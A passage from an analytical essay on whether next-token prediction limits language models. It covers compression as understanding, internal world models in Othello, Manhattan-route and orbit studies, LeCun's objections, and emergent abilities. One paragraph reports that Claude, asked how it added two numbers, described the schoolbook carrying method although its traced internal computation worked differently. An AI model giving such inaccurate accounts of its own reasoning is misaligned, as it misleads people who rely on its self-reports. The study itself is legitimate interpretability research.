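If the strong hypothesis were true, general intelligence would be a long way off however large the models became, and developers would need a different kind of system to reach it. New tasks often require output that conflicts with familiar wording, and more training text would help only if it happened to contain the case in question. The number of possible combinations of skills grows too quickly for training text to cover them all. With 100 skills, there are 3.9 million combinations of four and 75 million combinations of five.

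The invented-language results show that this argument fails for the better models, though these models still tend to favour familiar wording. The strength of that tendency depends on how a model is used. The same Qwen network scored 0.37 on the harder translation when it wrote a chain of thought and 0.18 when it did not, so at least part of the difficulty lay in applying what it had already learned.

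The remix claim also remains, but by itself it doesn't imply how far models are from general intelligence. It would if critics named procedures that models cannot acquire or combine. Training documents spelled out the procedures that Ruis and colleagues traced, so their study does not show whether a model can devise a procedure that no document describes.

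## The reply that good prediction is compression and requires understanding

Critics have often inferred a language model's limits from its training task, since it learned only to predict the next token. One reply is that models are indeed trained this way, but predicting text is hard, and past some point improving may require learning about whatever the text describes. This argument starts from an exact mathematical link between prediction and data compression, though the further step from compression to understanding is much less certain.

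### From probabilities to bits

The pretraining penalty for a token is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the textbook example, the penalty is 1.18 bits for "all", which has a probability of .44, and 3.64 bits for "that", which has a probability of .08.

These numbers are also the space the tokens take in a compressed file. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "All" might get the stretch from 0 to .44. If the text continues with "all", the method divides that stretch in the same way. The next word, "the", has a probability of .77, so "all the" gets the stretch from 0 to about .34. Any number within the final stretch identifies the text, and the method stores one with a short binary form. Here the digits 00 are enough, because they pick out the stretch from 0 to .25, which lies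 inside the final one. To recover the text, a program runs the same model and checks at each step which token's stretch contains the number.

A probable text gets a wide stretch, which takes few digits to specify. Apart from rounding errors, the file is less than two bits longer than the total length implied by the tokens' probabilities, however long the text is. Compression therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes.

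Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the minimum average code length for a source of text depends on how unpredictable the source is. A model reaches that minimum only if its probabilities match those of the source. Lowering a model's training loss is equivalent to shortening the text compressed with its predictions, and Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that developers already train language models for maximum compression.

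Arithmetic shows why compression might lead to understanding. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. Listing the last two digits of each pair's sum without using any pattern takes log₂ 100, or 6.64, bits per entry, about 66,000 bits in all. A two-line Python program that adds each pair and drops the hundreds digit reproduces the list in fewer than 500 bits. If someone deleted half the entries, the program would still give the right answers for them, which a stored table could not do.

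Andrei Kolmogorov generalized this idea in the 1960s by defining the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff applied a similar idea to prediction. His ideal predictor averages the predictions of all possible programs, weighting a program of n bits by 2⁻ⁿ. Its total loss in bits therefore exceeds that of any other program by at most that program's length. On a list of sums, its loss would exceed the addition program's by at most about 500 bits, however long the list was. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's procedure, or find the shortest program in every case.

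### Sutskever and Hinton's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the reply its best-known example in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and predicting that name well requires following the clues. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network that compresses it well acquires some representation of the process that produced it, which becomes more detailed as the network's predictions become more accurate.

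Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer whose Toronto laboratory Sutskever had worked in, made the same argument against people who called chatbots glorified autocomplete. He said that to be very good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." R&D World reported that he contrasted neural networks with older autocomplete programs, which could suggest "chips" because that word often follows "fish and".

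Sutskever developed the argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He wanted to explain why learning to predict raw text should help with any other task. Let X be a huge file of raw text and Y a file of data from the task. A good enough compressor, given the two files joined together, will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The reduction in length, compared with compressing each file separately, measures the structure they share.

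The ideal compressor would be Kolmogorov's shortest program that outputs the data. This program can be longer than another compressor's output by at most the length of that compressor's code, because it could include the code and run it. Sutskever proposed that training a neural network is a modest version of the search for this program. In his account, a network is a small computer, training looks for a program that it can run, and larger networks come closer to the ideal.

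He admitted that the theory still needed "lots of waving of hands". He also granted that there is a simpler explanation for why GPT models continue patterns, which is that patterns in documents usually continue. So he offered separate evidence from a 2020 OpenAI network that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better it predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from the network's internal state. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone in the audience objected that the order of the data makes no difference to Kolmogorov's compressor but does affect what a network learns.

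### Testing language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used language models with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale images and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the compressor. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model trained on text. The small transformer was trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file.

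| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set, a model trained on text compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them, while the small transformer more than doubled the size of those files. Chinchilla must have adapted to regularities in data quite unlike its training text. That is not the same as understanding a picture, though, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a predictor can save many bits by exploiting that alone. The Wikipedia result is also less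 impressive than it looks, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia.

Decompressing the file also requires the model's weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes for Chinchilla. If they count as part of the compressed file, a gigabyte of Wikipedia grows to 14,008% of its original size.

Delétang and colleagues also turned a compressor, gzip, into a predictor by measuring how much each possible next symbol would lengthen the compressed file. Its image completions were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Nobody thinks gzip understands anything, so the equivalence of prediction and compression can't by itself show that a language model understands, and any argument that it does has to rest on how well it compresses.

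Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher. The relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, and the line missed the scores by about 3 percentage points on average.

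This supports Sutskever's claim that ability grows with predictive accuracy, if benchmark scores measure ability fairly. It is weaker evidence about what produces that ability, because larger models with better data would tend to do well on both measures. The correlation was much weaker when the compressed text did not match the subject of the benchmark, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics analysis because those models had probably been trained on benchmark questions. All the models had only been through pretraining.

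*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison for programming, with more languages and kinds of task, and found a logarithmic relationship instead of a linear one. Better compression still went with better coding, but saving one bit did not always correspond to the same improvement.

### The blurry JPEG

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compression to argue for the opposite conclusion in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). The essay begins with a German construction company whose photocopier printed the wrong room sizes on a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored one image for three labels that looked alike. This is lossy compression, which permanently discards information, and the result was dangerous because the wrong numbers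 were legible.

Chiang suggests that ChatGPT is a similar copy of the web. It keeps the gist but loses the exact words, and its false statements are like the copier's wrong labels. He thinks losing the exact words also makes it look intelligent. A student who puts an idea in her own words seems to have understood it, so people assume the same of a chatbot that paraphrases.

Chiang accepts a good deal of Sutskever's argument. He says the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, and he applies the same reasoning to physics and economics. But he disagrees with Sutskever about how close actual models had come to this. GPT-3 was almost always right about sums of two-digit numbers but was right only 10% of the time about five-digit ones. Chiang argues that its mistakes showed it had not learned the rule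 for carrying, although the web is full of explanations of it.

Chiang and Delétang and colleagues also mean different things by a compressed text. Chiang treats a model's weights as a degraded copy of the web and its answers as attempts to restore parts of it. In the experiments by Delétang and colleagues, the model's probabilities and a short code together restore a text exactly, even if the text is new to the model. The comparison with a JPEG leaves out this ability to shorten documents written after training ended, since a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help to store another.

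Unlike many critics, Chiang said what would make him give up his analogy between language models and blurry JPEGs. He predicted that OpenAI would try to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data, because training on it would be like resaving a JPEG, which loses quality each time. The analogy would no longer apply, he said, if models began to produce text as good as their input, good enough to train new models on. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

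Developers now train reasoning models on chains of thought that the models wrote themselves. Sutskever had already told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that AI generated most of the data for reinforcement learning. This differs from recopying a picture because only correct answers earn a reward, so each round adds information. By Chiang's own criterion, his analogy no longer fits these models in fields where answers can be checked, though it may still describe how they recall an obscure fact.

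### Shortcuts and stored tables

Hinton's claim that understanding is "the only way" to predict well depends on how good a "really good" predictor has to be. GPT-3's trouble with carrying suggests how far a predictor can get without the rule. Suppose a learner adds the units and the tens separately but can't tell when to carry. In the list of 10,000 sums, it always gets the last digit right and narrows the tens digit to two neighbouring values. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce a carry, specifying which value is correct takes 0.99 bits per sum, so the list takes about 9,900 bits instead of 66,000. The learner has made 85% of the possible saving, but if it always guessed that there was no carry, it would get only 55% of the sums right.

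Real text is like this too. On the Wikipedia file, the small transformer removed 83% of the original size, while Chinchilla, with about 20,000 times as many parameters, removed 92%. In Sutskever's detective novel, if there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime saves 3 bits, while the rest of the book takes around 450,000 bits at one bit per character. A network could therefore predict detective novels very well without ever solving a case. But this also means that a large improvement in ability can produce only a small improvement in compression. Clues matter on earlier pages as well, and a method of reasoning that saves 3 bits in one book saves them again in thousands of other texts.

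Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, thinks people take such shortcuts too. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (Gelman, 2023) describes how he answers colleagues' questions in meetings by association, with whatever story or method comes to mind. This is often useful, but he says it feels different from stopping to work a problem out. A commenter on his post pointed out that nobody had shown understanding to be the only way to predict well. One could equally say that ChatGPT predicts well without understanding, so there must be another way.

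That reversal assumes its conclusion as much as Hinton's version does. Gelman's example can also be read differently, because his quick answers come after decades of careful work. Another commenter cited the psychologist Herbert Simon's theory that people turn chains of reasoning they have worked through into fast associations. If so, high-quality shallow answers may depend on understanding acquired earlier.

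Sutskever's argument also needs training to find short descriptions, and the training loss doesn't directly reward them, because it measures the bits needed for the text but not the bits needed for the weights. A network with billions of weights has room to store all 10,000 sums as a table, and the table would have the same loss on those sums as the addition rule. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues studied this difference in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, where "grokking" means a sudden change from memorising the training data to generalising perfectly. They found that without regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions, a network's complexity rose and stayed high as it memorised the data, and it never generalised. With regularisation, complexity rose at first and then fell as the network began to generalise.

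Large language models are also far too small to store their training text. At four characters a token, the 6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 take up about 24 terabytes, and a model the size of Chinchilla would be 0.6% of that. This favours learning general rules for anything common and varied, such as grammar or addition, but a model can still memorise a famous poem or use a rough rule for something rare. The University of Cambridge's *A Tutorial on Algorithmic Information Theory in Modern ML* explains that researchers have also used compression to derive guarantees about how well models with billions of parameters will predict new text. Those guarantees concern average prediction, so they would not establish whether a model had learned to carry digits in addition.

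### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Patel raised the objection that a model trained to predict what people write might be unable to become more capable than people. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person of exceptional insight would do. Even if no such person existed, a network that had learned how ordinary people's thoughts lead to their actions might be able to extrapolate. This is a conjecture that depends on how far models can extrapolate.

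Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has a better argument against the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) describes a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A person can write the page by picking primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it has to factor each product, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section by reporting what happened, but a model would have to work out in advance how the experiment turned out. Anyone can make a slip, but predicting exactly which slip a person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

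So the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement even after a model's ability exceeds that of the people who wrote the text. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. If that is right, knowing that a system learned through prediction tells us little about how sophisticated its abilities are.

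A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that examples of nearly perfect prediction are irrelevant if no network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, can come close to it. This is a fair objection to any forecast based on the argument. Yudkowsky replied to critics that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. Rewarding an ability doesn't ensure that training will produce it, and no language model will learn to factor enormous numbers instantly.

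Another commenter raised an argument from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and critic of language models. Pretraining measures predictions on text that people wrote, but a chatbot has to continue text it has written itself. One mistake, such as a chess commentary that says the queen has fallen when it hasn't, leaves the model continuing unfamiliar text and makes further mistakes more likely. Delétang and colleagues likewise found no strong theoretical guarantee that good compression leads to good generated text, though in practice the two tend to go together. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because models practise on their own output and can learn to notice an error and go back.

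The reply establishes that next-token prediction doesn't, in principle, limit a model to human ability, which removes one reason to think language models can't reach general intelligence. It doesn't include an estimate of how large a model would have to be or how much data it would need. Its defenders can also explain away any failure by saying that the model doesn't predict well enough yet, so as a claim about perfect prediction, the reply is no more testable than the loosest versions of the critique. Sutskever's claim that each gain in prediction brings more understanding can be tested if someone first specifies what would count as understanding. To find out whether a particular network has learned to carry when adding or uses a simpler approximation, researchers have to test it on unfamiliar problems and examine its internal states.

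## The claim that models have no model of the world

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claimed that a language model's text does not rest on any model of the world. Since 2021, researchers have examined the internal states of many networks, partly to check this claim, and their answers depend on what they count as a world model. Under a weak definition, a network has one if a simple program can read the current state of whatever the text describes from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. A strong definition also requires the network to have coherent rules for how that state changes, and its output to depend on those rules reliably, even in unfamiliar situations.

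Critics and defenders often mean different things by "world model." *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out conditions for the weak sense, in which the network's activations encode the state of the world. The program that reads the state from the activations must be simple, or it might compute the state itself. The state must also be harder to read from the input than from the activations, since otherwise the network has added nothing. The second condition rules out more than one might expect. Language models' activations encode geography, for example, but counts of which words occur together already contain a crude map.

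Their definition ignores performance, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table without having a model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, instead judged the outputs, testing whether they fit together into one consistent world. Yann LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts what state an action would lead to, so that it can plan. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that none of these would supply meaning, because a representation matters only through the people who interpret it, a view that no experiment on a network could count against.

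### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the team removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

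The team then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, it misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with at least 25% when it used activations from an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also edited the activations until the probe's output changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then checked which moves the model predicted. They tested 1,000 positions that cannot arise in legal play. On average, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.06 moves, compared with 2.59 if its predictions had stayed the same.

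*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed in 2023 that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player whose turn it is, which makes the board easier to read and edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

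These results refute the 2021 inference that a network trained only on sequences cannot contain a model of what produced them. They don't show how good such a model will be in a messier domain. Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and random games cover it far more evenly than the web covers everyday life.

### Rhymes and sums inside Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a study of a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, circuit tracing, approximates the network with components that are easier to interpret and traces how these affect one another and the output. In one test, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Components for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the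 model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* discusses a smaller case, in which Claude settles on "astronomer" before writing the article that precedes it. That article has to be "an" and not "a", so next-token prediction itself rewards looking a word ahead. Claude therefore plans over short distances, though it writes one token at a time. But circuit tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

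The researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. Together these can give the exact answer. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had found that other language models did arithmetic with a less orderly "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or with certain digits, and each raised the probability of the numbers that fitted. Many of these neurons acting together produced the correct answer.

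This is evidence against a world model of arithmetic in the strong sense. It is weaker evidence that models only memorise, because the rules apply to sums the model has not seen. How widely they apply depends on which patterns the neurons cover, so such a model would probably do worse on longer numbers unless it writes out the steps.

### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

The best evidence against the strong sense comes from networks that predict almost perfectly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues explain how a program can do this without a model of the world, using a simplified version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board.

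They then trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after distances were distorted to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

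To test for a coherent map, the team chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same turns after each. They also forced the networks to take detours. The table gives the results.

| Trained on | Legal next turn | Current intersection read by a probe | Same turns allowed after two routes (1 = always) | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with a random detour at 10% of turns |
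|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Distorted shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

All three networks have a world model only in the weak sense that a probe can recover their current location from their internal representations. The map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors do not explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

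The team also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4, the best model they tested, solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues as equivalent when they allowed the same arrangements.

### Planets without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

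The network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas found a different force law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. In a small trial, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's path and the force at ten points, but were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other points were poor.

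Othello networks also did badly on the team's main test of whether learning follows the state of the board. When fine-tuned to output the board, a network often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had recovered only as much of the board as its training task required. Training on Othello moves still helped a transformer learn to identify which colour had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training.

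Two studies from 2026 dispute the orbit result. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. In unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. A formula fitted to the probe's estimates contained Newton's inverse-square term plus a residue. The researchers blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the first part of the original experiment, which used our own solar system, but the five strange formulas came from further fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied masses. Their result also concerns the weak sense, since a probe that can extract the force doesn't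 show that the network would rely on it in a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the failure and attribute it to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make the predictions more stable. Their network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler had done, when given a long stretch of past positions, and computed forces when given only the most recent ones. The right set-up can produce a strong world model in a transformer, but the researchers chose that set-up knowing the physics.

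### LeCun's two reasons

LeCun thinks language models will never acquire a good enough world model, partly because text contains too little information. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he estimates a model's training text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the text. In another version of the comparison, reported by The Decoder, the two amounts are about equal, and LeCun stresses that a child learns about gravity and object permanence within months.

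Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the last, while people tend to write down what others don't already know. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn that objects persist and fall. The comparison is better evidence that children learn from less varied experience than models do. It is weak evidence of what models cannot learn, especially now that developers also train them on images and video.

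His other reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, independently of the others, and that the answer can never recover. The chance that n tokens are all right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded, in the words of a seminar at New York University that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* covers, that "auto-regressive LLMs are doomed". (Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it.)

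The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) notes, so the dispute is over the assumptions. LeCun himself granted that independence between errors is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose a model goes wrong with a probability of 0.1% at each token and, once wrong, repairs the mistake with a probability of 1% at each token. As the text gets longer, the probability that it is on course settles at 0.01 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling to zero. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that text unlike anything in the training data need not be incoherent or false.

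LeCun's worry is more justified when a model cannot detect its mistakes. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language models used as simulators become much less accurate as the simulation gets longer.

LeCun's alternative, a design called JEPA, learns from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that his contrast between predicting tokens and predicting states confuses what a model outputs with what it represents internally. Othello-GPT outputs moves, but its activations represent the state of the board. This answers the claim that language models have no state to plan with, but not Vafa and colleagues' finding that the state may be incoherent.

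### Frontier models in 2026

Newer language models show more ability and some of the same unevenness. In 2023, researchers tested whether models could track objects that a text moved between boxes. Models trained only on text, with up to 175 billion parameters, failed entirely. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models less than a hundredth of that size can do this, and do it better than people on natural stories. But *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the models it examined gather the relevant sentences when the question comes, rather than updating a full record of the boxes as they process the text.

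Researchers also use language models to simulate other environments, which is close to LeCun's sense of a world model. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) measured how often a model gave exactly the same result when it simulated the same action again. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about 83% to 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always changed the right variables, and their inconsistencies were mostly small differences in coordinates or wording. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model specifically to predict what a terminal, a search engine or another environment will return after an action.

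Another approach is to have the model write its world model as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that in tests from November 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid programs for all 27 open-ended cases, while three other models did so for 16 or 17. The programs differed considerably in structure. Claude Opus 5's usually included chance and GPT-5.6 Sol's almost never did, perhaps because an open-ended situation allows several reasonable descriptions.

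*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) sides with LeCun, arguing that next-token prediction is the wrong objective. In its planning experiment, an agent with an explicit simulator behaved more stably than language models given the same written rules, which made invalid moves and lost track of the state. But the simulator was derived from the text of the rules, which counts somewhat against the claim that text contains too little information. The paper also warns against generalising from one controlled task.

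### A missing architecture or a matter of degree

If LeCun is right, general intelligence depends on an architecture that developers have yet to prove at scale, and larger language models will not bring it closer. Developing that architecture would take a long time, because it would have to match today's language models and then surpass them.

If partial world models improve with training, they differ from complete ones in degree, and the Manhattan results give some idea of how much data it would take to close the gap. The network trained on distorted routes and the one trained on random walks had the same size and architecture, but with detours at 10% of turns, the first produced valid routes 3% of the time and the second every time. Better coverage in the training data made the difference. But the random walks came to 4.7 billion tokens, about a million for each intersection, and the network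 trained on them still failed half the time to recognise that two routes had led to the same place. Learning the rest of the world at that rate would take far more text than people have written, so models would have to learn more efficiently or get the coverage from their own practice.

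## Emergent abilities and "sparks" of general intelligence, and how critics answered

The claims about meaning, copying and world models all infer what a language model cannot do from how it learns. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), most of them Google researchers, collected cases that made such inferences look risky. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A critic who had tested only the smaller models could easily have concluded that language models could not acquire the ability.

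### Abilities that appeared with scale

Most of these cases used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt without training the model any further. The best-known case is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of these problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Scores also jumped on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Nobody had set these tasks for the models during pretraining.

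The most awkward case for the critique was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or its objective of predicting the next word might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of architecture and objective, then beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

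But the list does not show that the abilities arose without relevant training data. Pretraining contained no addition exercises as such, but the web has plenty of sums, word puzzles and Persian text. The cases are therefore evidence against claims about the limits of next-token prediction, but they offer little evidence on whether skills come from the training data. Size was also not the only cause. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two models more than twice as large did not, and they suggest better training data as one reason.

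### The argument that the jumps are a mirage

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that abilities seemed to emerge suddenly because of how tests were scored. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

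| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it half as much, from 0.8 to 0.95, adds 49. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 200 questions, a model with p = 0.5 has an 82% chance of getting none right, so it would usually score zero even though it has some ability.

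Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether emergence depends on the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

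The argument disputes that the ability appears suddenly, but not that it exists. In the table, the weakest model gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts and the strongest gets it right three times in five, a difference that matters to someone who needs the answer. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The smoother metric can also be misleading. Berti and colleagues use the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

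The mirage argument also counts against critics who treat a low score as a permanent limit. If a model can score zero on a test while getting most tokens right, failing the test is weak evidence about what the next model will do.

### Sudden in one network, gradual across many

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all emergence is a mirage, and later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy and two continuous measures began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Berti and colleagues, however, describe a study of more than 5,700 public models on 12 benchmarks that found gradual and sometimes uneven trends but no sharp transition.

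Differences between training runs of the same model explain much of the conflict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small Qwen model, reset part of its final layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0%, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model three times as large scored around 25% or better in all 80 runs. So each network either acquires the skill or does not, but the probability that it does rises gradually with size. A graph with one network at each size can therefore show a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck. In this experiment, much of the jump came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a more basic skill than the scores suggest.

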